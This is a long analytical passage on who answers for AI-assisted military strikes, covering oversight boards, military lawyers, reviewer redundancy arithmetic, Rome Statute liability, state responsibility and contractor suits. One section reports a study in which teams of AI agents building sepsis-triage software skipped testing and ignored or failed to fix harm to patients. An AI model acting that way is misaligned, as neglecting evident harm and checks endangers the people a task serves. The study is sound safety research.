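The new checks could make it easier or harder to hold people responsible. A commander who overrides a specific flag such as "possible school" would find it very hard to plead ignorance afterwards. But if the software raises no flag and the building turns out to be a school, the reviewers have a better excuse than they had at Minab, because they relied on a system designed to find such errors.

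### How far responsibility was diluted

Many people could have found out that the building in Minab was a school, and one analyst apparently did, seven years before the strike. But that analyst had no power to stop the strike, and the commander who did reportedly did not know that the building was a school. The case therefore differs from the responsibility gap that philosophers usually describe, in which a learning machine does something that nobody could have predicted.

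The number of checks probably also gave false comfort. If five reviewers each independently missed 30% of errors, only about one error in 400 would get past all of them. At Minab, the officers who set the coordinates worked from the outdated entry, and the lawyers and commanders probably relied on it too, so their approvals added much less protection than the same number of independent checks would have. Each person could also reasonably assume that somebody else had checked whether the facts were current.

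Adding contributors does not reduce each person's blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them. A commander who disregarded a warning is no less at fault because an agency neglected its database in 2016. But a long chain of contributors gives people many partial excuses, which an outsider can test only with access to the records.

The unpublished report could therefore change the verdict considerably. It may show that a particular commander saw a warning about this target and approved it anyway. In that case, at least one person had enough knowledge and control to deserve serious blame, and the problem is that nobody has held that person accountable. If instead a staff officer switched off thousands of alerts at once and the commander never saw them, responsibility was more genuinely diluted.

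The lessons of the case for AI depend just as much on what Maven did. If the software nominated the building, or displayed it without its warning, then the people who designed that display and chose to depend on it should be among the main subjects of the inquiry. If Maven only carried over an old list, the same disaster could have happened with a spreadsheet, and Minab is mainly evidence about databases and haste. One strike also cannot show whether AI made mistakes more or less common across the campaign. That would require a count of wrongful strikes among the roughly 13,000 targets that American forces hit in the first weeks, which the Pentagon has not published.

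## Whether oversight bodies restore accountability or dilute it

After a disaster like the Minab strike, governments often add a reviewer, such as a lawyer, an ethics board or a new office. A reviewer can catch an error that everyone else missed. But other people may check less carefully because the reviewer exists, and one more person may have a partial excuse at an inquiry.

### When a body acts and what it can do

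An oversight body reviews systems or decisions without making the decisions itself. It may examine software before anyone uses it or a single strike, or investigate after people have died. It may have a veto or only the power to write a report.

| Body | When it acts | Usual power | What it can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board that reviews a new AI system | Before use | Advice, sometimes a veto | Whether the tests were good enough, and for which uses |
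| Supplier's ethics board | Before a product goes on sale | Advice | Its recommendation |
| Military lawyer | Before a strike | Advice | The legal opinion, given the facts in the file |
| Civilian-harm specialist | Before and after strikes | Advice | Warnings about civilians, and lessons from past errors |
| Inspector general, audit office or inquiry | After harm | A report | The accuracy of its findings |

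A body with a veto has some control over the outcome, so it can deserve blame for what it lets through. An adviser has less control, though bad advice can still be a serious fault. Many oversight bodies can only advise or report. Stanford Law School (2026) examined institutional models for overseeing AI in American criminal justice, including federal advisory committees, which make recommendations, and agencies such as the GAO, which issue oversight reports. Officials can ignore both, including criticism like the GAO's of the Pentagon's target database six years before Minab.

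An article in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on whether a reviewer exists and too little on the reviewer's authority. It argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system, require more review and accept responsibility when things go wrong.

An oversight body that approves a system should not also judge it after a failure, because it would have its own approval to defend. In aviation, separate investigators examine accidents.

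### Sienknecht's AI oversight body

Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at European University Viadrina in Germany, has proposed an oversight body to deal with responsibility gaps. She writes about the "resort to force", a government's decision whether to go to war, rather than the choice of targets once a war has begun. AI could influence this decision by, for example, predicting that a neighbouring state is about to attack.

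Sienknecht (2024) starts from the premise that using lethal force is ethically unacceptable if no responsible person can be blamed for wrongdoing. Because software cannot bear moral responsibility, she proposes proxy responsibility, in which a named person takes on responsibility for a system's output. She argues that the more autonomy a machine has, the denser the web of human responsibility around it must become.

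Sienknecht's later conference paper, *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), proposes dividing the decision process into compartments and creating an AI department that connects the institutions involved. In a policy brief published by Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, she writes that its members would be experts in law, ethics, technology and civil society, together with developers, decision-makers and "integrators", who fit the software into an organisation's existing work. The department would sit alongside other parts of the military, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems, and would advise the people deciding whether to use force.

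The brief does not assign each member a specific responsibility, but an example shows how that might work. Suppose a government wants software that estimates the chance of an invasion from satellite images and reports of troop movements. The developer could answer for the error rate found in testing, the integrator for whether the software receives current data, and the lawyer for the advice on whether such an estimate can support a claim of self-defence. The decision-maker would answer for how much weight they gave the estimate. If the software then gave a false alarm over a military exercise, an inquiry would know whom to ask about each step. It is harder to say what the ethicist would answer for, beyond perhaps raising foreseeable objections.

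Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, attributes the responsibility gap to the opacity of AI and the problem of many hands. Her proposed oversight body would address opacity by bringing together people who understand different parts of the system, and the problem of many hands by designating someone in advance. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe the result as designated actors assuming responsibility for actions that could not otherwise be attributed to anyone. Sienknecht claims only that the body creates the preconditions for holding individuals responsible, so someone must still hold them responsible.

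Proxy responsibility could do a lot for accountability, because a person who has accepted the role must explain what happened. It does less for culpability, because agreeing to answer for an output does not make someone blameworthy if they could not have known it was wrong. Sienknecht concedes that a substitute is "never as good as the original". Proxy responsibility is more convincing when it comes with duties that a person can perform. A member of an oversight body who promised to test the software and never did is at fault in the ordinary way, but one who had no time or authority to test it has only agreed to be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

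The proposal would also work differently if an army used it for targeting. Governments rarely decide whether to go to war, so a board could examine the AI's contribution to each decision, but it could not do that for 1,000 targets a day. It would have to review the software in general and leave individual strikes to officers, so its members would be accountable for the system but not for any particular death.

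Australian intelligence agencies already have boards of roughly this kind. In the same collection of briefs, Sarah Logan cites a report in which the country's inspector-general of intelligence and security found many agencies proactive in organising AI governance boards and attentive to ethics. Logan wants the agencies to discuss the accuracy of their tools too, because she thinks ethical use requires well-informed scepticism.

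### How a board can supply two excuses

Suppose a board clears a targeting system in January, and in June a commander uses it to approve a strike that destroys a family's home. The commander can truthfully say that experts had cleared the system, and the board can truthfully say that it only gave advice and never saw this target.

The board may even have widened the responsibility gap. A commander who relied on untested software would be easy to blame. Once a panel of experts has approved the software, relying on it looks much more reasonable, so the commander is harder to blame, and the board does not necessarily take on the blame instead.

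Approvals also go out of date. Erpenbach, writing about company boards in *Board Oversight of AI*, points out that a system can keep its approval while its role quietly changes. The supplier may update the model, or staff may start ranking documents with a tool meant to summarise them. People may also defer to a tool introduced as decision support and sign off as a formality, so that its output becomes the decision in practice. By June, the commander in the example might be ranking new targets with software that the board had cleared only for summarising intelligence about earlier ones.

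Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine military oversight, even though it nominally satisfies the requirement for a human in the loop.

However, both excuses depend on a vague approval. The board could have cleared the software only for fixed military sites, with images less than 90 days old and a second source for every building, and recorded the error rate it found in tests. A commander who then approved a strike based on a ten-year-old database entry would have broken a written condition and could not use the board's approval as an excuse. If the strike met every condition but the true error rate was three times the recorded one, the board's members would have to explain their tests.

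The commander and the board would therefore answer for different things. Since blame is not a fixed quantity, the board's responsibility need not reduce the commander's. An inquiry could also compare what each of them did with the written conditions and test results. Erpenbach would add a periodic check that the system still influences the same decisions, and would treat model updates and new uses as possible reasons to reopen the approval.

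This reply works only if the board writes specific conditions and somebody enforces them. A board under pressure to help deploy a system may prefer general language, which also protects its members. Even with a good board, the tests may have been sound and the commander may have met every condition. The relatives would then have a better explanation but perhaps nobody to blame.

Checking conditions also takes time. In another brief in Erskine's collection, Osonde Osoba supports governance programmes for military AI but describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient programmes weaken deterrence by slowing the defending state's decisions.

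### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose that 100 nominated targets are wrong. One reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses 20 of them. If a second, equally careful reviewer checks independently, an error gets through only when both miss it, so they miss 4. But if each reviewer relaxes because the other exists and catches only 50%, together they miss 25, which is worse than one careful reviewer working alone.

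| Arrangement | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 20 |
| Two who each catch 80% | 4 |
| Two who each catch 55% | about 20 |
| Two who each catch 50% | 25 |
| One who catches 80%, one who catches 10% | 18 |

If two independent reviewers each catch a share *c* of the errors, together they miss (1 − *c*)². The original reviewer missed 0.20, so two reviewers do worse than one if each catches less than about 55%. With three reviewers, the break-even point is about 42%. A larger group can therefore perform as well even if each member is less careful, but its size may also make members less careful.

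The last row of the table shows that a second reviewer who does almost nothing still helps slightly, as long as the first reviewer keeps working properly. The pair does worse than one careful person only if the first reviewer also becomes less careful. An army that adds a legal or ethical check late in the process should therefore watch whether the analysts who work earlier become less careful.

This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose stale data causes 15 of the 100 errors, and nobody can detect those 15 from the file. The first reviewer catches 80 of the remaining 85. A second reviewer who reads the same file will catch nearly all of the other five, but none of the 15, so the pair misses about 15 errors instead of four. If stale data had caused all 20 of the first reviewer's misses, the second would have added nothing. Using the second reviewer's time to obtain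 a new satellite image could have helped far more.

The political scientist Scott Sagan described problems like these in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about whether extra guards make nuclear facilities safer. Extra guards can all fail for the same reason, and each new guard could be an insider who helps a thief. Guards can also shirk because each assumes that somebody else will deal with a threat. Sagan also worried that people overcompensate, taking more risks because they believe the extra protection has made them safer.

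In targeting, headquarters might overcompensate by hiring a second team of reviewers and then doubling the target list. If the proportion of wrong nominations stays the same, there are now 200 errors to find. Each reviewer would have to catch about 68% of them to keep the number missed at 20.

An army can test whether its reviewers have relaxed by having two people review the same nominations without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each finds 50 errors, including 25 that the other also finds. If they work independently, this overlap suggests that each catches about half of all errors and that there are about 100 in total. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations. The method can't count errors that are invisible to both reviewers, so in the stale-data example it would give an estimate of 85 and miss the other 15.

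### What happened in teams of AI agents

Nobody seems to have measured shirking among reviewers in a real targeting cell. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured something similar in teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to trade missed cases against money. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

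With the three models that showed the largest gaps, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 35 to 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. With two less capable models, the difference was about five points or less. The teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

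Ordinary review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review each other, having the manager review everything, and telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these closed the gap in the sepsis task. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report their concerns to the manager.

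Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao's theoretical paper, which defines diffusion of responsibility differently, also favours giving a single agent authority over the outcome.

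The study used only Anthropic's Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. People may also relax for different reasons than AI agents do. An agent that ignores a problem outside its assigned module may be following its instructions too narrowly, while an officer may be tired or afraid of a superior. The result is still a reason not to assume that more review means more safety. The safety lead had to look at the whole system and could change it, and few of the human bodies that oversee targeting can do both.

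### Military lawyers

Lawyers are often the last reviewers before a commander decides. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states that have joined it to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The United States has not ratified it but provides such advisers as a matter of policy, leaving the decision to commanders. The Israeli government says its military lawyers' legal opinions bind commanders, which is closer to a veto.

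Legal review gives both the commander and the lawyer an excuse, because the commander relies on the lawyer's opinion and the lawyer relies on the analyst's facts. If those facts are wrong, a strike can kill a family even when the legal advice is sound.

A lawyer can become a more independent check by asking about the evidence, such as how old the newest image is, whether a person or software first identified the building, and whether anyone has looked for signs that civilians use it. The lawyer doesn't need to know how the model works to ask these questions. If the lawyer records the answers, an inquiry can later tell whether the commander knew about a weakness in the case. But a lawyer with two minutes per target will probably have to accept the file as it is.

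The lawyer must also be able to object without suffering for it. American law forbids defence officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers. It also allows a command's lawyer to communicate directly with the lawyers of a higher command, and so to go around a commander who will not listen. In February 2025, Hegseth nevertheless removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks". The advice was never binding, so much of its influence depended on commanders taking it seriously and on lawyers being willing to give unwelcome opinions. The dismissals probably made some lawyers more cautious, though nobody has measured this.

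### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past incidents, spread the lessons and help train staff. It also placed specialists in military commands, where they could help planners understand how civilians lived around a target and challenge assumptions about who was there. According to Crootof, the plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians.

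None of these specialists could veto a strike, but they could still be a better check than a second person reading the same target file, because they brought different information. Someone who knows that families in a district sleep on their roofs in summer, or that an earlier strike mistook a water container for a bomb, may notice errors that can't be seen from the file alone.

The about 166 people hired under the plan also had civilian harm as their main job. Analysts and commanders share that duty, but they are under pressure to produce and strike targets. When Hegseth eliminated the positions, the duty went back to people with less time for it. No one was left responsible for some of the work, including an update of the no-strike list that might have protected the school at Minab. Congress had written the center into law in 2022, but that did not protect it from the cuts.

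It is much harder to say how many lives the offices saved. They lasted less than three years at full strength, and there seems to be no public comparison of error rates before and after. Crootof cites research on special operations that found missions succeeded more often as the rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but the correlation counts against the assumption that protecting civilians makes an army less effective.

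The offices also helped the Pentagon work out, after strikes, whom it had killed and why. In Erskine's collection, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends civilian-casualty reviews as a model for reviewing AI errors, and urges defence departments to be open about those reviews. The American cuts removed many of the people who would have known how to carry out such reviews.

Responsibility is easier to assign for the closure than for neglect of a database, because the decision to eliminate these positions had an identifiable decision-maker, while neglect can involve dozens of officials over ten years.

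### Ethics boards at suppliers

Companies that sell AI can set up their own boards. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines one as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Its examples range from Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, to a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders. Even a board with binding powers can depend on the company it oversees. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Oversight Board's work, which Just Security calls a vulnerability.

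Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so at that time. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones for use in schools. Axon had paused the project in response to the criticism by the time nine members of the board resigned.

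The board had influence while Axon was willing to listen, but no power to stop an announcement that most of its members opposed. The members who resigned made clear that they did not support the drones. That matters for accountability, because a company can otherwise use its advisers' reputations to reassure customers while ignoring their advice. But a member can resign only once, and Axon formed a new advisory council later the same year.

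A board at a military supplier would probably have less influence. Crootof argues that private companies are a poor check on the misuse of military AI, because contractors have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do and are protected from product liability. Much of the work is also secret. Axon's former advisers could explain publicly why they resigned, but advisers who quit over a classified targeting system might not be allowed to tell anyone what was wrong with it.

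## Who can be held liable in law for an AI-assisted attack

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) considered whether a programmer, a manufacturer, a commander or the robot itself would end up in court if a "killer robot" broke the law. With decision support, the obvious first candidate is the commander who approved the attack. Suppose software flags a building as an enemy command post, an analyst confirms the flag, and a commander approves a strike that kills a family at home. Prosecutors could charge the commander with a war crime or with failing to control subordinates. The family could seek compensation from the state or from the company that built the software. Each route requires different proof, and most fail if everyone honestly believed the software.

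### The commander's state of mind

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines two war crimes that might apply to an AI-assisted attack. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

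Under Article 30, the court can normally convict only someone who acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness of a relevant fact, or awareness that a result will follow in the normal way.

The commander meant to bomb the building but did not know that it was a home. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence when it removes the required state of mind. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) suggests that the issue is whether relying on faulty AI intelligence was a reasonable mistake. But Article 32 does not mention reasonableness, and even a foolish belief can remove intent if the commander really held it. Reasonableness matters mainly as evidence of what the commander believed. Judges may not accept that a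 commander who had watched children playing outside the building took it for a headquarters.

The second crime does not fit either, because the commander expected no civilian deaths. It would fit better if the software had been right about the target. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 in which Israeli forces used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. People within the military had warned beforehand that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The use of AI may not complicate accountability much here, although Scharf and Bazzy think it does. A court would ask what harm the officers expected and whether they knew it was clearly excessive, and the software gives them no excuse on either point.

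Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who suspects that a flag is wrong and attacks anyway is criminally liable. Many legal systems call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a result as a real possibility and accepting it, and is close to recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, however, refers to what "will" occur. An early ICC decision read it as including *dolus eventualis*, but ICC judges have since read it as excluding it. Scharf and Bazzy rely on scholarship that would include it. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, writes that these crimes require direct intent, but expects AI to lead to a legal test based on knowledge and risk.

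Known error rates might give prosecutors another argument. In the earlier example, a commander approves 200 nominations without checking them, and the software that produced them has a known error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is about 1 in 28,500. The commander is therefore almost certain that some strikes will hit the wrong people, but can still believe that each one is probably lawful. A prosecutor could try to charge the whole series of strikes as one attack. The defence would reply that every large air campaign is almost certain to kill some civilians, and that knowing this is not a crime in itself. No court seems to have decided the point.

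National military law can punish lesser faults, such as neglect of duty. After the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime because it judged the errors unintentional.

### Which countries the Rome Statute binds

About 120 states are parties to the Rome Statute, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia. The United States, Israel, Iran, Russia, China and India are not. The ICC can try crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory and crimes that a member's nationals commit elsewhere. An American commander who bombed a home in a member state could therefore face charges in principle. For a strike in Iran, such as the one on the school in Minab, the court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to refer the case.

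The ICC asserts jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine joined the court in 2015, which Israel disputes. The court can take a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. Courts in some countries can try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, but they first need to get hold of the suspect and the evidence.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by people under their control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who knew or "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

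A commander can be convicted under the "should have known" standard only if someone else committed a crime that the commander should have known about. Failing to ask how reliable the software was is therefore not enough on its own. The table compares an analyst who commits a crime with software that makes an error.

| What Article 28 requires | Analyst who knows the building is a home but nominates it anyway | Software that mislabels the home |
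|---|---|---|
| Forces under effective control | The analyst answers to the commander | The commander can switch the software off, but it is a tool, not a member of the forces |
| A crime by those forces | Probably, once the strike takes place | None, since software has no criminal intent or knowledge |
| The commander knew or should have known | Perhaps, if the analyst had passed on false nominations before | The commander may know the error rate, but that is a risk of mistakes, not of crimes |
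| Failure to prevent or punish | The commander ignored the warning signs or covered up the crime | The commander could have limited the software's use, but nobody can punish it |

In the original example the analyst made an honest mistake, so no subordinate committed a crime and Article 28 does not apply. Bo cites *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, an article by the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro whose title makes the same objection for autonomous weapons.

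Even when a subordinate is guilty, the test for holding the commander liable can be stricter outside the ICC. In the Blaškić case, cited by Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard. They required that the commander actually had information giving notice of crimes, and held that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Malik and colleagues, who write about cyber weapons, conclude that knowing what a system could do is not enough to meet this test. They note that the ICC's Article 28 is deliberately broader, but warn that a commander may get no warning from a system working at machine speed.

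### "Digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to solve this problem by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders must train their subordinates, intervene before they break the law, and discipline them if they do. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the law of war and correcting its errors. Intervening would mean monitoring the software and overriding it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the software, after investigators had examined its records. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders of the parts of the system they influence.

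These duties are sensible and would make it harder for a commander to claim that the software was the technicians' responsibility. But calling software a subordinate does not give it a guilty mind, so the crime that Article 28 requires is still missing. If judges ignored that, the result would be strange, because an officer who carelessly trusted software about a house would commit a war crime, while one who carelessly misidentified the same house through binoculars would not.

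Superior responsibility is even harder to extend to developers. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. It also requires effective authority and control, and an engineer at a software company usually has no power to stop a strike.

Scharf and Bazzy's second idea uses Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons but had not carried out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy compare targeting software to Katanga because both make it possible for others to kill. They would call the software a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold people liable as accessories for knowingly relying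 on it in ways that made unlawful attacks more likely.

The comparison leaves out the requirement in Article 25(3)(d) that a contributor either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga's fighters meant to attack civilians, but nobody in the bombing example had that intention, and the software could not have had it.

Scharf and Bazzy also hope that accessory liability would deter people from choosing to stay ignorant about how their systems work. A knowledge requirement may instead encourage such ignorance, because someone who never reads a system's test results faces less risk of liability. At one point they suggest extending liability to people who "should have known", which would remove this incentive, but Article 25(3)(d) does not contain those words.

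One argument for reinterpreting existing law rather than writing a new treaty is that governments are reluctant to accept new limits and might use the negotiations to weaken the Geneva Conventions. That concern is reasonable, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Although it covers definitions of crimes rather than ways of taking part in them, a defence lawyer would surely invoke it against the concept of a "digital" accomplice.

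The proposal seems most persuasive for a commander who keeps ordering analysts to approve the software's nominations despite receiving repeated reports that it marks family homes. But such a commander may know that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events, so a prosecutor might not need the new concepts.

### Heller and Bo on whether AI makes the gap worse

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers, whose judgement suffers from bias, negative emotions and physical limits. He also rejects the objection that such weapons leave nobody accountable. Soldiers commit no war crime if they destroy a vehicle they genuinely but wrongly believe is an enemy tank, or if their normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks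 an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the gap in wars fought by human soldiers alone.

Bo agrees that human warfare already has such a gap, but gives two replies. The first is that nobody can compare the two gaps cleanly. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. People and AI also increasingly work together, so when an analyst confirms an AI system's incorrect flag, it is hard to say whether the analyst or the machine made the error.

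Her second reply is that the existing gap is avoidable, because it results partly from laws aimed at intended harm and partly from a lack of political will. Bo also suspects that the word "mistake" often hides failures of a whole system. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes in which the person estimating casualties feels pressured by the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and each can believe that the deaths were not their fault. She expects criminal cases to focus more on failures of supervision, and warns that courts could otherwise blame the nearest operator.

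Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that whether autonomous weapons comply with the law as well as soldiers do is an empirical question, and that a state wanting to use such a weapon must show that it does at least as well. He accepts that Israel's use of the decision-support systems Lavender and Gospel is a cause for concern. But he argues that software which helps soldiers identify targets more accurately would "enable" rather than hamper them, and that people sometimes reject good advice. He does not return to the accountability gap.

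Heller is right that, in law, a commander who trusted faulty software escapes conviction for the same reason as one who trusted a lying informant. His comparison is less helpful for measuring the responsibility gap, because software with a lower error rate can still make more errors by finding more targets. If analysts find 100 targets and 10% are wrong, they cause ten wrongful strikes, while software that finds 1,000 with 5% wrong leads to 50, perhaps with nobody criminally liable for any of them.

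Bo's second reply is sound even if AI proves more accurate than people, because a long history of excusing careless strikes is a reason to change the law for strikes both with and without AI. She says less about what the new law should be, particularly how great a risk a commander would have to ignore to commit a crime.

### State responsibility

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. The main rules are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles generally do not require anyone to have had a guilty mind.

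Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, examines whether AI could prevent an attack from being attributed to a state, since attribution depends on human conduct. Decision support falls into what she calls a grey area. The state is responsible through the analyst's conduct if the analyst exercised judgement, and through the officials who decided to adopt and deploy the system if the analyst's approval was superficial. Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, similarly bases the state's responsibility on the commander who authorises the system's use.

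An air force is an organ of the state, so its conduct is attributable to the state without proof that the state had effective control over the particular operation. Lawyers sometimes invoke the demanding effective control test, which the International Court of Justice applied in the *Nicaragua* case, but Malik and colleagues point out that this test is for groups outside the state.

The family would have more trouble proving a breach. Boutin notes that a state incurs no responsibility under these rules for damage it causes without violating international law, so the deaths alone may not be enough. The family's best argument is probably that the military failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They could try to show that the newest image was three years old, or that the analyst had 20 seconds to review the flag. But if staff had checked two recent and independent sources and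 both were misleading, there may have been no breach.

Boutin argues that a breach can also happen long before an attack. States must make sure that the AI they develop or buy can comply with the law of war. She rejects wilful blindness and commercial secrecy as excuses. A ministry that never tested its targeting software could therefore be in breach before anyone used it. A state responsible for a breach must stop the wrongful conduct, offer appropriate guarantees that it will not recur, and make reparation.

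Few families benefit from these rules. Their own government usually has to bring the claim, and it may not want to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and courts in other countries generally give a foreign state immunity for what its armed forces do in war. American law allows many negligence claims against the government, but it excludes any claim "arising out of the combatant activities" of the military in wartime, according to a case summary from the U.S. Supreme Court. Crootof adds that even when a state is held responsible, individual civilians are not guaranteed compensation.

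### Accidents and "war torts"

If the commander was honestly mistaken and the staff took every feasible precaution, the deaths are not a war crime, and the state probably did not breach its legal obligations. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) addresses this problem for autonomous weapons, which could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* explains that under existing law, the person who deployed such a weapon would be directly liable only if they intended civilian harm or foresaw that it was reasonably likely.

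Crootof borrows from tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm without convicting them of a crime. She proposes holding states liable for serious violations involving these weapons, even when no individual has committed a crime. In her 2026 article on Minab, she supports compensation more generally, for civilians harmed in wartime accidents.

The broader version suits decision support better because, if only autonomous weapons triggered liability, a state could avoid it by having an officer click "approve". Under a general scheme, the family could receive recognition and money without proving what the commander knew. Crootof also expects such schemes to give institutions a reason to prevent accidents. Boutin suggests that states discuss strict liability, which applies without fault, as a possible rule for military AI. Scharf and Bazzy oppose strict liability because they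 believe serious crimes should require a guilty mind, but that objection does not apply to compensation, which does not involve a criminal conviction.

The scheme faces other objections. States would have to agree to it, and those that carry out the most air strikes would pay the most. Taxpayers would bear the cost, so officers who took too little care might face no consequences. A wealthy state might also come to treat the payments as an ordinary expense of war, especially if they were small.

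The scheme would also have to define which deaths qualify. If it covered only mistakes, families would have to prove that one occurred, and the evidence is often in records that the attacking state keeps secret. If it covered every civilian death, families would need much less evidence, but states would also have to pay for deaths that the law of war permits. That might be fair to the families, but governments would be much less likely to accept it. Armed forces already make some voluntary condolence payments, but they do so without admitting liability, and families have no legal right to the money.

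### Makers and contractors

The engineers who trained the model may have finished their work years before the attack, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all made decisions after them. Bo expects criminal courts to connect a developer to the attack by asking what the developer could foresee, but warns that the opacity of some AI methods may make that impossible. The clearest case for liability would be an engineer who knowingly trained the software to mark civilians as targets.

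A civil claim against the company does not require criminal intent. But as Crootof notes, contractors' protection from product liability leaves taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians to bear the losses from defects. The day before her article appeared in April 2026, the US Supreme Court narrowed one of the contractors' main protections in *Hencely v. Fluor*. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, had sued the contractor Fluor, accusing it of negligently supervising an employee who carried out a 2016 suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan.

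The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026) reports that lower courts had blocked the negligence claim against the contractor, Fluor, because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that contractors have this protection only when their conduct can reasonably count as the government's own, and Fluor had allegedly violated the government's instructions. The dissenting judges warned that such lawsuits could expose sensitive combat documents and interfere with the government's ability to wage war.

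After *Hencely*, a company that delivered targeting software exactly as the Pentagon ordered it would probably still have a defence, but one that skipped tests required by its contract or concealed a high error rate would be in a weaker position. In the 1988 *Boyle* case, the Supreme Court protected manufacturers whose products followed reasonably precise specifications approved by the government. That test is harder to apply to machine learning, because a ministry may specify how accurate a model must be, but nobody specifies in detail how it should tell a command post from a house.

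The family would also face obstacles that Hencely did not. He sued over the supervision of a worker on an American base, while they would be asking a court to examine the choice of a target. The company would argue that the commander's approval caused the deaths, and the government might refuse to release the evidence. Congress could also restore the wider protection by law, an option the Congressional Research Service describes. If the family won but the government had agreed in the contract to cover the company's losses, the government would have to pay, and the company would have little financial reason to improve the software.

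## AI alerts and the use of force by police

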